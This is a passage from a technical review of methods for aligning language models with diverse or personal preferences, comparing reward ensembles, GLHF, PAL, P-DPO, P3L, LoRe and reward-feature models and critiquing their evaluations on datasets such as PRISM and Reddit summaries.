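This test is easy to pass when annotators are closely divided. Two opposite reward functions with equal weight predict a 50–50 split on every pair, and they beat the best single function whenever the average majority is below 75%. The average majority was 63% in MultiPref and 74% in HelpSteer2, so an ensemble could pass the test on those datasets without learning anything about people's preferences. The test was harder on PersonalLLM and a set of Reddit summaries, where the average majorities were 76% and 84%.

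The method needs several votes on each pair from people drawn at random from the population the system will serve, but it doesn't need group labels or annotator identities. The developer must also decide how many reward functions to train. If the system were extended to a new country, people there would have to vote on a sample of pairs. If the existing reward functions could reproduce those votes with different weights, the developer would only need to change the weights. Otherwise, the developer could use the staged method to add a reward model fitted to the remaining errors and train a policy on it. Halpern and colleagues haven't tested either kind of update.

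An ensemble could ignore a small community and still have a low error. A community that makes up 5% of the population can shift any vote share by at most 5 points, so an ensemble that ignores it but matches everyone else perfectly has an error of at most 0.0025. Halpern and colleagues show how to remove outliers, the reward functions that disagree with the population unusually often, with a limited loss of calibration. A reward function that accurately represents a small community with unusual preferences might be one of these outliers.

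### Guarantees for groups that overlap

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, still use groups, but allow members of a group to disagree and people to belong to several groups. Their method, GLHF, learns a policy from comparisons without fitting a reward model. It applies to one prompt with a fixed list of candidate responses, and each person in the training data compares one pair of those responses.

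The method measures a policy's distortion separately for each group. A group's ideal policy is the single set of response probabilities that would give its members the highest average value, chosen with exact knowledge of how much each member values each response. Distortion is the average value members would get from the ideal policy divided by the average value they get from the actual policy. A distortion of 1 means the policy does as well as the ideal, and higher numbers are worse.

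With separate groups, a developer could simply train one policy for each. With ten overlapping groups, there could be as many as 1,024 combinations of memberships, each needing its own data. GLHF avoids this by letting each comparison inform every group the person belongs to:

1. Give each group a specialist, which is a set of response probabilities, and a weight.
2. When a person arrives, mix the specialists for all of that person's groups according to their weights.
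3. Show the person two responses. Move each of those specialists towards the winner, and raise the weights of the ones that favoured the winner more than the mixture did.
4. After the last comparison, average the mixtures from all the rounds to get the final policy.

With enough data, the distortion for every listed group is at most

(β / 2) · (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1)

where β measures how reliably people choose the response they value more. The limit is 1.08 when β is 1 and 2.07 when β is 4. It keeps growing with β because reliable choices reveal which response a person likes better but not by how much. The amount of data required depends on the size of the group. For the same error limit, a group with 1% of the population needs about ten times as many people in the training data overall as a group with 10%.

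Brodkey and colleagues also prove a tighter limit for groups whose members mostly agree. Suppose members would get an average value of 0.90 if each received their favourite response, and the best single policy for the group gives them 0.85. With β at 4 and plenty of data, the tighter limit guarantees that GLHF gives them at least 0.80, while the general limit guarantees 0.41. Disagreement within a group weakens the guarantee but does not remove it.

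Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups based on traits such as age, gender and coffee expertise. The distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that learned one policy for everyone. Serving the coffees at random gave a distortion of 1.12, so most of GLHF's advantage came from avoiding the harm that the single policy did to some groups. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas. The distortion for the worst-off group was 1.07 for GLHF, 1.36 for the single policy and 1.74 for random answers. In both tests, the researchers picked the groups after examining a reserved part of the data, partly because the groups had distinctive preferences.

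GLHF requires the developer to list the groups before training and to know which ones each person belongs to, both in training and in use. It also assumes that the training data comes from the population the policy will serve. A new user from a listed group does not have to make any comparisons, which is the intended convenience of demographic labels.

People from a new country would receive a mixture based on the listed groups they belonged to, such as women or people over 50. But the guarantee for people over 50 covers the average member in the original population, and people over 50 in the new country might want something quite different. To extend the guarantee to them, the developer would have to add the country to the list, collect comparisons from its people and run the training again.

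## PAL, which describes a new person as a mix of learned prototypes

PAL, short for "pluralistic alignment", is a 2024 method that learns a small number of typical preferences, called prototypes, from everybody's choices and describes each person as a weighted mix of them. Adding a person only requires finding their weights, which takes a few of that person's comparisons between responses. PAL doesn't use demographic labels, which require no comparisons but can only place a newcomer in a group that the developer has listed. It works well when the newcomer resembles the people in the training data, but fails when no weighted mix of the prototypes matches the newcomer's preferences.

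### Ideal points and preference mappings

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, describe two versions of the method. PAL-A builds on the ideal point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950. Each response is a point in a space, each person has an ideal point in the same space, and people tend to prefer whichever response lies closer to their ideal. PAL-A adds the assumption that person i's ideal point is a mix of K prototypes, p₁ to p_K:

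a_i = w_i1 p₁ + … + w_iK p_K

The weights are not negative and sum to one. A learned function f converts prompts, responses and ideal points into positions that reflect how people judge similarity. The reward for response y to prompt x is then

r_i(x, y) = −‖f(x, y) − f(a_i)‖²

(The paper leaves out the minus sign and treats lower scores as better.)

Suppose that responses differ only in length and that the prototypes sit at 50 and 250 words. A person with weights of 0.25 and 0.75 has an ideal length of 200 words, so they prefer a 180-word response to a 250-word one. A simple weight on length couldn't express an ideal length, because it would always favour either the longer response or the shorter one.

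PAL-B replaces the ideal point with a direction that depends on the prompt:

r_i(x, y) = f(y) · [w_i1 g₁(x) + … + w_iK g_K(x)]

In PAL-B, each prototype is a function g_k that turns a prompt into a vector of d numbers, and the function f does the same for a response. PAL-B scales every vector to length one, so a response scores highest when its vector points in the same direction as the person's mix of prototypes. Because a prototype depends on the prompt, it can favour short answers to trivia questions and long answers to medical ones, whereas a person's ideal point in PAL-A is the same for every prompt. Chen and colleagues recommend PAL-B as the default because PAL-A can take more engineering to work well.

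Multiplying out the PAL-B formula gives

r_i(x, y) = w_i1 r₁(x, y) + … + w_iK r_K(x, y), where r_k(x, y) = f(y) · g_k(x)

PAL-B is a set of K reward functions, weighted separately for each person. It resembles the weighted sum of objectives, except that it learns these functions from people's choices, so a designer doesn't have to name them.

### What a newcomer has to supply

Everyone shares f and the prototypes, and only the K weights differ between people. Training starts from random values. Each step uses a random batch of comparisons, computes the mix for each person who made them, and adjusts the shared parts and those people's weights to predict the choices better. The developer chooses K and has to know which comparisons came from the same person. In the "Tiny" versions of PAL, f and the prototypes are small networks on top of a frozen language model, while the "Large" versions also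 train the language model.

To add a new user, the developer fits K new weights to that person's comparisons and keeps the rest of the model fixed. Because the weights sum to one, with two prototypes there is only one number to estimate. Before the new user has made any comparisons, the system can use the average of the existing users' weights.

Park and colleagues also freeze a shared representation and fit a short list of numbers to each new person, but their numbers can take any value, including negative ones. PAL only allows weights that blend its learned prototypes. This restriction helps when comparisons are scarce, since even badly estimated weights produce a blend of tastes that the model has already learned. However, PAL can't accurately represent people whose tastes fall outside those blends.

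### The Reddit summary test

PAL's main test on new people compares it with P-DPO, a personalised form of direct preference optimization (DPO) that Li, Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024). P-DPO learns an embedding (a list of numbers) for each user and places it in front of the prompt. One variant learns each user's embedding separately, while another builds it as a weighted combination of K cluster vectors, much like PAL's prototypes. Both also learn a generic embedding for anyone the system doesn't know. In the Reddit experiment, the training loss gave equal weight to predictions made with the personal embeddings and predictions made with the generic one.

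Li, Zhou and colleagues used OpenAI's Reddit summaries, but replaced the workers' real choices with a rule based on length. Of the ten workers with the most comparisons, they made seven always prefer the longer summary and three always prefer the shorter one. Chen and colleagues trained PAL on the same ten workers, with two prototypes. For newcomers, they took 31 other workers and randomly assigned 70% to prefer longer summaries and the rest shorter ones. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each method identified the preferred summary. PAL received ten comparisons from each newcomer, and the other methods received none.

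| Method | Seen users | Unseen users |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 58.9 | 55.4 |
| P-DPO, individual embeddings | 91.0 | 55.3 |
| P-DPO, five clusters | 91.1 | 54.6 |
| PAL-A-Tiny | 52.9 | 50.1 |
| PAL-B-Tiny | 79.5 | 74.9 |
| PAL-A-Large | 90.0 | 73.4 |
| PAL-B-Large | 92.8 | 91.6 |

PAL-B-Large scored barely a point lower on new users than on seen users, while P-DPO's score dropped to that of ordinary DPO. With only one prototype, PAL-B-Large scored 60.0% on seen users, so its success depends on having a second one.

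P-DPO's score falls for newcomers because it gives them all the same generic embedding. Li, Zhou and colleagues designed it this way so that it would match ordinary DPO when nothing is known about a person. In their test set, 64% of the newcomers' comparisons came from workers assigned to prefer longer summaries. The other group always disagrees with them, so a method that ranks summaries identically for everyone can't score above 64%.

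The 36-point gap between PAL-B-Large and P-DPO therefore mostly measures the value of asking newcomers for comparisons. A developer could do the same with P-DPO by freezing the language model and fitting a new embedding, or only five new cluster weights, to each newcomer's choices. Chen and colleagues didn't include that baseline. They took the P-DPO scores from the earlier paper, which used a different set of unseen workers, so the two methods' scores on newcomers aren't exactly comparable.

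The simulated tastes also made the newcomers very easy to place. A single comparison shows whether someone always prefers the longer or the shorter summary, and the training data already contained both tastes, so all 31 were new people from known groups. A rule about length is also a poor stand-in for a real preference. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that their policy gave no summary at all to the three workers who preferred short ones, which is the ideal answer under the rule.

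Not every version of PAL did well on new users. PAL-A-Large scored 90.0% on seen users but only 73.4% on new ones. Giving it 100 comparisons from each new user raised this only to 74.4%, so a shortage of comparisons wasn't the main problem. If all the new users contributed equally, a model that always predicted a preference for long summaries would score about 70%, so PAL-A-Large may have misplaced many of the users who liked short ones.

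PAL does less well on real preferences. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) reports that PAL picked the preferred answer only 54% to 57% of the time on PRISM conversations selected to be hard to judge.

P-DPO can also adapt to a new person using a written description of them. Li, Zhou and colleagues tested this on PRISM, where participants had described themselves and their preferences. GPT-4o judged that P-DPO's answers beat or tied with ordinary DPO's in 62% to 66% of 76 cases. Ordinary DPO had the same descriptions, so the advantage came from the learned embeddings. However, the results combine ten seen and ten unseen users, and the unseen users had no embeddings of their own.

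### Images, and datasets with little disagreement

Chen and colleagues also tested PAL on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset in which people chose between two AI-generated images for the same prompt. On the first version of the dataset, PAL-B-Tiny picked the preferred image 71.1% of the time, compared with 71.9% for PickScore, a much larger reward model. The second version's test set overlaps heavily with the data used to train PickScore. On the part that doesn't overlap, PickScore scored 68.0%, while PAL scored 70.0% when trained on the same version as PickScore and 70.5% when trained on the newer one.

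These scores show that PAL's small networks can predict image preferences well, but the scores involve no personalisation. Chen and colleagues doubted that the Pick-a-Pic labels reflected different tastes, so they used a single prototype, which gives everyone the same reward function. People disagreed on only 701 (5.6%) of the 12,487 training pairs that more than one person had labelled, and on none of the pairs with several labels in the validation and test sets. Zhang and colleagues found far more disagreement in their two datasets of chatbot answers.

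Pick-a-Pic's labellers probably agreed because they followed a rubric, which told them to consider how attractive each image was and how well it matched the prompt. People who apply the same criteria will often agree even if their own tastes differ. Recruitment can have a similar effect. Labellers for ImageReward, another image dataset, were hired partly for their agreement with researchers, and OpenAI's summary project kept only workers who agreed well enough with the researchers' judgments. That screening may help explain why clustering the real choices of those Reddit workers improved accuracy so little. A method can therefore look unnecessary on a dataset if the rubric or recruitment had already removed most of the disagreement.

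To add disagreement among Pick-a-Pic users, Chen and colleagues split them into two equal groups and simulated a preference for red tones in one and blue tones in the other. They tinted either the winning image in the group's favoured colour or the losing image in the other colour. When they tinted every pair, PAL scored 95.2% and a reward model shared by both groups scored 75.4%. They also set some users aside as newcomers, but the published results cover only users from the training data.

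### How many comparisons a newcomer needs

Chen and colleagues prove two bounds for PAL-A in the case where f is linear. Let D be the number of features that describe a response, N the number of people in the training data and m the number of comparisons from each person. Earlier work on ideal points, without prototypes, had bounded the error for people in the training data by roughly √(D/m) once N was at least about D². PAL-A's bound in the same situation is roughly

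√(K / m)

The number of comparisons each person must make therefore grows in proportion to K, the number of prototypes, and not to D, the number of features. D may be a thousand or more for a language model, while K might be two or five.

For a newcomer, the bound is roughly

√((D² + DK²) / N) + √(K / m)

The first term is the error in the shared parts and the second is the error in the newcomer's own weights, as in Park and colleagues' bound. If D is 1,000, N must be well above a million for the first term to be small, however many comparisons the newcomer makes. The Reddit model learned from ten people, so its success with newcomers is due more to their simple tastes than to the theorem's guarantee.

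In a simulation with five prototypes and less clear-cut tastes, newcomers had to supply about 40 comparisons before PAL predicted their choices roughly as well as those of existing users. In another test, simulated people with interests such as art or mathematics said whether they agreed with various statements. Newcomers again needed more comparisons as the number of prototypes rose.

The newcomer bound assumes that newcomers come from the same distribution as the people in the training data, and it limits only the average error across newcomers. It also measures error relative to the best model with K prototypes, not to perfect predictions. If even the best mix describes a group badly, PAL can satisfy the bound and still be wrong about that group.

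### Outside the convex hull

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL will not generalise to people outside the convex hull of its prototypes. Suppose PAL-B has learned two prototypes that are the same for every prompt. One rewards warmth and points in the direction (1, 0), while the other rewards brevity and points in the direction (0, 1). A person with weight w on the first prototype then has the direction

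w(1, 0) + (1 − w)(0, 1) = (w, 1 − w)

If two responses are equally brief, a warm one at (1, 0) scores w and a cold one at (−1, 0) scores −w, a gap of 2w. Since w can't be negative, no permitted mix gives the cold response a higher score. If choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the probability PAL can predict for someone picking the warm response ranges from 50%, when w is 0, to 88%, when w is 1.

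A new group that dislikes warmth and doesn't care about brevity has the direction (−1, 0), and its members pick the warm response only 12% of the time. The lowest rate PAL can predict is 50%. More comparisons from the group push w towards zero, so the model scores every response only by its brevity. If warmth and brevity are unrelated in the responses, this model predicts the group's choices no better than chance.

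The problem is harder to spot when the two qualities are correlated. If warm responses tend to be long, a model that rewards brevity will often pick the cold response and seem to have learned the group's taste. It will fail once the policy starts to write responses that are both brief and warm.

If every prototype in PAL-B prefers one response to another, so does every mix of them. The same holds for PAL-A when f is linear. For example, if the prototypes' ideal lengths are 50 and 250 words, no mix of them can represent someone whose ideal is 400 words. Both prototypes prefer a 240-word response to a 400-word one, so PAL-A will always predict that this person does too. When f is a neural network, PAL-A mixes the prototypes before applying f, which can change the shape of the set of reachable ideal points. But the prototypes and f still determine that set before the new person arrives.

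The two prototypes for warmth and brevity cover only a quarter of the possible directions in their plane. K prototypes at right angles in K dimensions cover 1/2^K of the directions, which is less than 0.1% for ten prototypes. The practical problem is smaller than this suggests, since few people want answers that are cold, rambling and wrong. Still, adding prototypes doesn't automatically cover everyone, especially if people disagree about whether a quality is good or bad.

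In the hospital example, paramedics whose tastes lie halfway between the nurses' and the doctors' get a weight of one half on each prototype, and PAL needs only a few comparisons to serve them. The chaplains are outside the hull because neither prototype rewards tone. Someone who agrees with the nurses about wound care and with the doctors about discharge letters may also be outside it. PAL-B's prototypes can change with the prompt, but a person's weights can't, so an equal mix would give this person a compromise on both subjects.

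With too few prototypes, PAL can fail to represent even the people in its training data. Chen and colleagues simulated three groups, each with its own ideal point. PAL predicted 72.2% of choices correctly with one prototype, 84.0% with two and 91.3% with three. When there were two prototypes, one ended up near one group and the other roughly midway between the remaining two groups.

### Allowing negative weights

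Allowing negative weights is the obvious way to represent a group that dislikes something others like. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) does this in a system meant to keep up with changing values. The system learns a set of reward functions once, then fits weights on those functions for new people. The experiment used simulated people from three centuries, who judged responses by six moral concerns. Sixteenth-century traditionalists gave equality an average weight of −1.0, while twenty-first-century progressives gave it +1.2. With negative weights allowed, the fitted rewards ranked pairs of responses correctly 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the century.

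This freedom causes a problem when there are few comparisons. If a newcomer's choices are perfectly consistent, ordinary fitting can make the weights grow without limit. Freedman prevents this by penalising large weights. The experiment also made the task easier by supplying the six concerns in advance, so nobody cared about anything the system couldn't measure.

P3L, the method in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026), keeps the weights positive but includes the opposite of every direction. It converts each recorded movement of a robot or simulated car into a list of numbers and subtracts the loser's list from the winner's in every comparison. It then uses principal component analysis to find the main directions in which these differences vary. To weight each direction for a newcomer, P3L takes the geometric mean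 of the probabilities that the direction gives to the newcomer's choices, then scales the weights to sum to one.

In the example above, P3L would have four directions: warmth, coldness, brevity and length. Suppose a newcomer picks the cold response over the warm one. Coldness gives that choice a probability of 0.88, warmth gives it 0.12, and brevity and length each give it 0.5. Scaled to sum to 1, these become weights of 0.44, 0.06, 0.25 and 0.25. Brevity and length cancel out, leaving a net preference of 0.38 for coldness, which is the right direction.

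Kalra and colleagues tested P3L on newcomers whose goal was missing from the training data. In one task, each user wanted a robot arm to reach one of four targets. In the other, users of a driving simulator cared about speed, staying in the right-hand lane or avoiding collisions. After 30 comparisons from the newcomer, the version of P3L trained without labels showing who made each comparison predicted 94% of the newcomer's choices in the arm task and 78% in the driving task. VPL, a method that infers a hidden vector for each user, predicted 42% and 43%.

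This is a harder test than PAL's Reddit experiment because the newcomers wanted something that nobody in the training data had wanted. However, some of the new goals were nearly the opposite of old ones. For example, reaching the left target conflicts directly with reaching the right one, so reversing a direction would help. The tasks also involved simple movements with a few known goals, and P3L has not yet shown similar results with language.

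Reversed directions alone wouldn't help the chaplains, since the opposite of a preference for brevity still doesn't involve tone. But P3L, like PREC, may retain qualities that no existing user cares about, because swapping the winner and loser of a comparison only reverses the sign of their difference, which has little effect on the directions that principal component analysis finds. A similar method for text might retain tone if the responses varied enough in it.

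PAL learns f from people's preferences, so it could lose tone in the same way as Park and colleagues' representation. Chen and colleagues suggest that a future version could keep learning new prototypes as people arrive. If f preserves tone, the hospital could leave it frozen and train one more prototype on the chaplains' comparisons. Otherwise, the hospital would have to retrain f as well, which could change the rewards of every nurse and doctor already in the system.

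## Shared reward functions with personal weights: LoRe and reward features

PAL-B gives each person a weighted sum of shared reward functions, but it computes those functions only by comparing a vector for the prompt with one for the response. LoRe ("low-rank reward modeling") keeps the weighted sum without that restriction. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) reported that, with about four comparisons from each new person, LoRe predicted new people's choices as accurately as those of the people it was trained on. A later team re-ran the test and got a much lower score. Both teams split people into training and test groups at random, so the new people came from the same population as the training group. Few researchers have tested on a kind of person left out of training entirely, and the clearest numbers come from simulated robots and drivers.

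### The low-rank formula

LoRe adapts collaborative ranking, a method from recommender systems. In a film recommender, each person's reward for each film can be put in a table with a row per person and a column per film. Most cells are empty because most people have seen only a few of the films. Collaborative ranking fills them in by assuming that every row is a mix of a few basic rows, which makes the table "low-rank". The system learns the basic rows from everybody's comparisons, so each person only has to supply enough comparisons to determine their own mix.

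A table of chatbot responses would have far too many columns. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 32,000^2,048 possible texts of 2,048 tokens. LoRe therefore replaces the basic rows with B reward functions, R₁ to R_B, which can score any response y to any prompt x. Person i's reward is

r_i(x, y) = w_i1 R₁(x, y) + … + w_iB R_B(x, y)

The B functions form a reward basis that everyone shares. Each person's weights are nonnegative and sum to one, so LoRe has the same convex hull limit as PAL.

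Training chooses the basis and everyone's weights together to minimise

Σ over people i of [ average over i's comparisons of −log σ(r_i(chosen) − r_i(rejected)) ]

Averaging within each person first gives someone with five comparisons the same weight as someone with 500. This doesn't protect small groups, though, because a group with 1% of the people still gets only 1% of the total weight.

To add a newcomer, the developer freezes the basis and minimises the same loss over the newcomer's B weights. Suppose there are two basis functions. The newcomer picks an answer that the first function scores 1.5 higher than the alternative and the second scores 2.5 lower. Putting all the weight on the first function makes this choice most likely, so the fitted weights are 1 and 0. If the newcomer then picks an answer that the first function scores 1.0 lower than the alternative and the second scores 2.0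 higher, the fitted weights become about 0.72 and 0.28. With only a few comparisons, each one can change the weights a lot.

In their experiments, Bose and colleagues used a frozen copy of Skywork-Reward, a public reward model that represents each response as 4,096 numbers just before computing its final score. Each of LoRe's basis functions is a weighted sum of those numbers. With ten basis functions and 643 people, LoRe learns about 47,000 parameters, compared with about 2.4 million for the versions of PAL and VPL in the same tests. The team chose the number of basis functions, B, between 2 and 50, by checking accuracy on held-out data.

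The experiments measured only how well LoRe predicts choices. To produce responses, a developer could train one policy for each basis function and blend the policies using a person's weights, as in rewarded soups or MPO.

### Variational preference learning

The main alternative to LoRe is variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues proposed in 2024. In VPL, an encoder network converts a person's comparisons into a hidden vector, which the reward model takes as input along with the response. Training adds noise to the vector so that the reward model also learns to give sensible scores for vectors that no training user has. A newcomer's comparisons go through the encoder with no fitting, which is quick but only works if the encoder has learned to interpret comparisons from people like the newcomer. Kalra and colleagues also found that the encoder needs a fixed number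 of comparisons, so they had to train a new VPL model for each number they wanted to test. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) points out that VPL's original test on language included no newcomers. The test's four simulated raters, who cared about helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions respectively, were all in the training data.

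### Three tests with people divided at random

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on simulated people, on the workers who compared Reddit summaries, and on PRISM. They repeated each experiment 20 times.

The simulated people came from PersonalLLM, a dataset of 10,402 prompts, each with responses from eight language models. Ten public reward models have scored every response. Bose and colleagues created 1,000 training users and 1,000 new users by giving the ten reward models random weights that sum to one, with a parameter α that controls how evenly the weights are spread. When α is 0.001, almost every user's preferences follow a single reward model, so there are ten types of people with about 100 training users each. Even when α is 0.1, which Bose and colleagues call "near uniform", one or two reward models usually dominate. Each training user supplied 45 comparisons and each new user supplied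 nine. Each comparison was between the user's favourite and least favourite of the eight responses.

For the Reddit test, the researchers kept the 40 workers who had made at least 50 comparisons. They used 20 for training and the other 20 as new users, with 50 comparisons from each new user. The table shows the percentage of new users' choices that each method predicted correctly.

| Test | Pooled | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
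|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, α = 0.001 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 86.5 | 93.3 |
| PersonalLLM, α = 0.01 | 87.2 | 84.1 | 87.1 | 93.6 |
| PersonalLLM, α = 0.1 | 93.1 | 92.8 | 91.8 | 96.1 |
| Reddit, 100 comparisons per training user | 60.0 | 62.1 | 64.9 | 66.2 |
| Reddit, 150 comparisons per training user | 64.3 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 66.7 |

The PersonalLLM test suits LoRe unusually well. Each simulated person's reward is exactly a weighted sum of a few functions, with nonnegative weights that sum to one, as LoRe assumes for everyone. The new users' rewards are also built from the same ten reward models as the training users' rewards.

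With the Reddit workers, who are real people, LoRe's lead over the pooled model was smaller. It was 6.2 points when each training user supplied 100 comparisons and 2.4 points when each supplied 150. The lead shrank mainly because the pooled model improved with more data, so part of the 6.2-point lead was probably due to the pooled model having too little data.

PRISM is the hardest of the three tests because it has many people and very little data on each. The dataset contains 8,011 live conversations between participants and 21 language models. Bose and colleagues dropped participants with fewer than six conversations and randomly divided the rest into 643 training users and 643 new users. They used half of each person's conversations for training or fitting and the other half for testing. This left an average of 3.84 comparisons per training user and 3.87 per new user to learn from.

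The pooled model predicted 64.0% of choices by training users and 61.0% of choices by new users. VPL scored 64.6% and 58.2%, and PAL scored 70.8% and 59.0%, so both did worse than the pooled model on new users. LoRe scored 71.0% on both groups, ten points above the pooled model on new users.

### Later results on PRISM

In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) reran LoRe and competing methods while testing their own method, Meta Reward Modeling, which learns starting weights that adapt quickly to a new person. They filtered PRISM by the same rule, split the users randomly in half 20 times and also used features from Skywork reward models. The table compares the two sets of results, in per cent. "Starting model" is Skywork-Reward without further training.

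| Method | Original, seen | Original, unseen | Re-run, seen | Re-run, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.8 | 57.3 | 59.5 | 59.5 |
| Pooled | 64.0 | 61.0 | 64.3 | 64.2 |
| VPL | 64.6 | 58.2 | 64.6 | 64.0 |
| PAL | 70.8 | 59.0 | 61.7 | 61.4 |
| LoRe | 71.0 | 71.0 | 63.0 | 63.1 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | – | – | 65.3 | 65.2 |

In the re-run, LoRe scored 63.1% on new users, about eight points lower than in the original paper and one point below the pooled model. PAL no longer showed a large drop from seen to unseen users. On Reddit, LoRe beat the pooled model on new users by only 0.8 and 0.6 points.

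In the original results, the starting model scored 1.5 points higher on the training half of the PRISM users than on the other half. This is odd because the model had not trained on either half, so it should score almost the same on both over 20 random divisions, as it did in the re-run.

The size of LoRe's original lead is also hard to explain. If everybody had the same weights, LoRe would be a single weighted sum of Skywork's 4,096 numbers, like the pooled model. The ten extra points must therefore come from personal weights fitted to about four comparisons per person, or from a difference in how the researchers trained the two models. Because PRISM participants judged their own conversations, the weights could also partly reflect which subjects a person likes to talk about.

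The two teams seem to have prepared the data somewhat differently. In the re-run, the starting model scored up to two points higher on PRISM and five to six points higher on Reddit, although a different version of the model could also explain this. Neither gap on PRISM is large enough to explain LoRe's fall.

Other results on PRISM are closer to those of the re-run. The pooled model in *PEBS* scored 64.00%, almost the same as Cai and colleagues' pooled model. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used Ryan and colleagues' filtered set of hard-to-judge PRISM conversations. With 8-billion-parameter models, the pooled reward model scored 63.3%, ahead of two personalised methods, VPL at 58.3% and PAL at 56.7%. These scores can't be compared directly with LoRe's 71.0% because the conversations were filtered, and *P-GenRM* did not test LoRe.

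P-GenRM did better than the pooled model. It is a language model that reads a person's past choices, writes a description of the person and a scoring guide for the current prompt, and scores the responses against the guide. It picked the preferred response 65.3% of the time. This rose to 68.1% when it combined scores from 16 guides for the user with scores based on the choices of eight similar users. When Zhang and colleagues used only the scores based on similar users, accuracy fell to 57.7%, well below the pooled model, so even users the system judged similar were poor substitutes for one another.

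On this evidence, LoRe's 71.0% is a weak basis for claiming that four comparisons are enough to learn a person's tastes. Gains over a good pooled model on PRISM are more typically one or two points, and P-GenRM needed a lot of extra computation to gain five points. Cai and colleagues also found that their method improved slightly with a second basis function, but not noticeably with more. Either these people's preferences vary in fairly simple ways, or a few comparisons per person are too few to reveal anything more complicated.

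Average accuracy can hide poor results for some people, so Cai and colleagues also measured accuracy for the lowest-scoring tenth of new users. It was 36.1% without meta-learning and only 37.9% with the full method. The model may not be less accurate for these people than for others, even though both figures are well below guessing. If a model were 63% accurate for everybody and each person had ten test comparisons, the lowest-scoring tenth would average about 36% by chance alone. To identify people for whom the model really is less accurate, researchers would need more comparisons from each person or a second set to retest the low scorers.

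### How many people and how many comparisons

Barreto and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, independently developed nearly the same design, which they called a reward-feature model. The main difference from LoRe is that the weights can take any value, including negative ones. Fitting a newcomer's weights is ordinary logistic regression, which has a single best solution that is easy to find.

Their theory deals with how to collect the training data. Suppose m people each supply n comparisons. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the gap between a reward model's average loss on the training data and its average loss across the whole population is at most about

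√( (V_within / n + V_between) / m )

V_within measures how much the loss varies among one person's comparisons, and V_between measures how much the average loss varies from person to person. Collecting more comparisons from the same people shrinks only the first term. With 20 people, some uncertainty remains no matter how many comparisons each person makes, because those 20 may not be typical of everyone else.

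For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when every comparison comes from a different person. If V_within is 0.09 and V_between is 0.01, 100 people with 100 comparisons each give a value of about 0.010, while 10,000 people with one comparison each give about 0.003. In practice, however, a developer needs several comparisons from each person, because one comparison gives very little information about that person's weights. The theory also assumes that future users come from the same population as the people who supplied the data. A company that collected one comparison each from 10,000 Americans could reliably estimate how well its reward model works for Americans, but not for other people.

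To test the design, Barreto and colleagues simulated people who liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a text, such as its length, its share of adverbs and how many of its words also appeared in the prompt, which gives 8,192 possible people. They trained a small language model, Gemma 1.1 2B, on choices by 60 of them and tested it on 500 others drawn in the same way. The reward-feature model had to learn 32 features of its own without being given the 13 properties. The table shows its accuracy for the new people.

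| Comparisons from each new person | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8 |
| 3 | 57.5 |
| 5 | 58.9 |
| 10 | 70.5 |
| 30 | 76.6 |
| 90 | 79.0 |

A pooled reward model scored 62.6% without any comparisons from the new people, so personal weights made predictions worse until each newcomer had supplied more than five comparisons. PRISM has four per person, which is below that threshold. The threshold may differ for real people, whose tastes may be easier or harder to learn than the simulation's 13 independent likes and dislikes, and LoRe's restricted weights should be less erratic when data is scarce. A cautious developer could start each newcomer on the pooled model and switch to personal weights only once those weights predict that person's choices better.

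Barreto and colleagues also tried refitting only the last layer of the trained pooled model for each new person. With ten comparisons, this scored 62.9%, almost the same as the pooled model. They conclude that a reward model trained without data on who made each choice doesn't learn the features on which people differ. Another possible reason is that the last layer has 1,024 weights, which is a lot to fit to ten comparisons.

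If their explanation is right, LoRe may have the same problem, because in its experiments the basis was built on a frozen reward model trained for everybody. Suppose half of the people behind that model's training data liked formal answers and the other half disliked them. The two preferences would cancel out, so training would do little to make the model represent formality. LoRe's basis functions can only recombine features that the frozen model represents. Training the earlier layers too, which Bose and colleagues suggest as an option, could avoid this but would require more data.

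### Leaving out a whole kind of person

Barreto and colleagues tested what happens when somebody follows a reward model that nobody in the training data follows, which a random split of PersonalLLM users can't show. They treated each of the ten reward models as a person, trained on the choices of nine, and used 50 comparisons to adapt to the tenth, holding out each model in turn. They did the same with eight public reward models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of chatbot responses. Because reward models tend to agree with one another, the researchers kept only pairs on which at least three of them had disagreed with the majority.

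In most cases, the reward-feature model matched or significantly beat both the pooled model and the version with a refitted last layer. The paper presents the accuracies only in charts. The experiment also had no matching run that included the newcomer's type in the training data, so it doesn't show how much leaving that type out reduced accuracy.

The held-out reward models may not have been very unusual either. Six of the eight in the UltraFeedback test come in pairs from the same developer, so when one of these was held out, the other was still in the training data. All of the models also learned from human preferences, and each reflects an average over many people, which smooths out individual quirks. Barreto and colleagues expect real individuals to benefit more from personal weights. They may be right, but people could also want things that none of the shared features capture.

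Another test varied the chance that people in the training data liked any given property, while keeping it at 65% for each of the 500 new people. Both models performed worse when the chances differed, but the pooled model's performance fell much more. The test changed the shares of known tastes without adding new ones, since every combination of likes and dislikes was possible in both populations. Personal weights handle such a change well because, unlike a pooled model, they don't depend on how common a person's tastes are.

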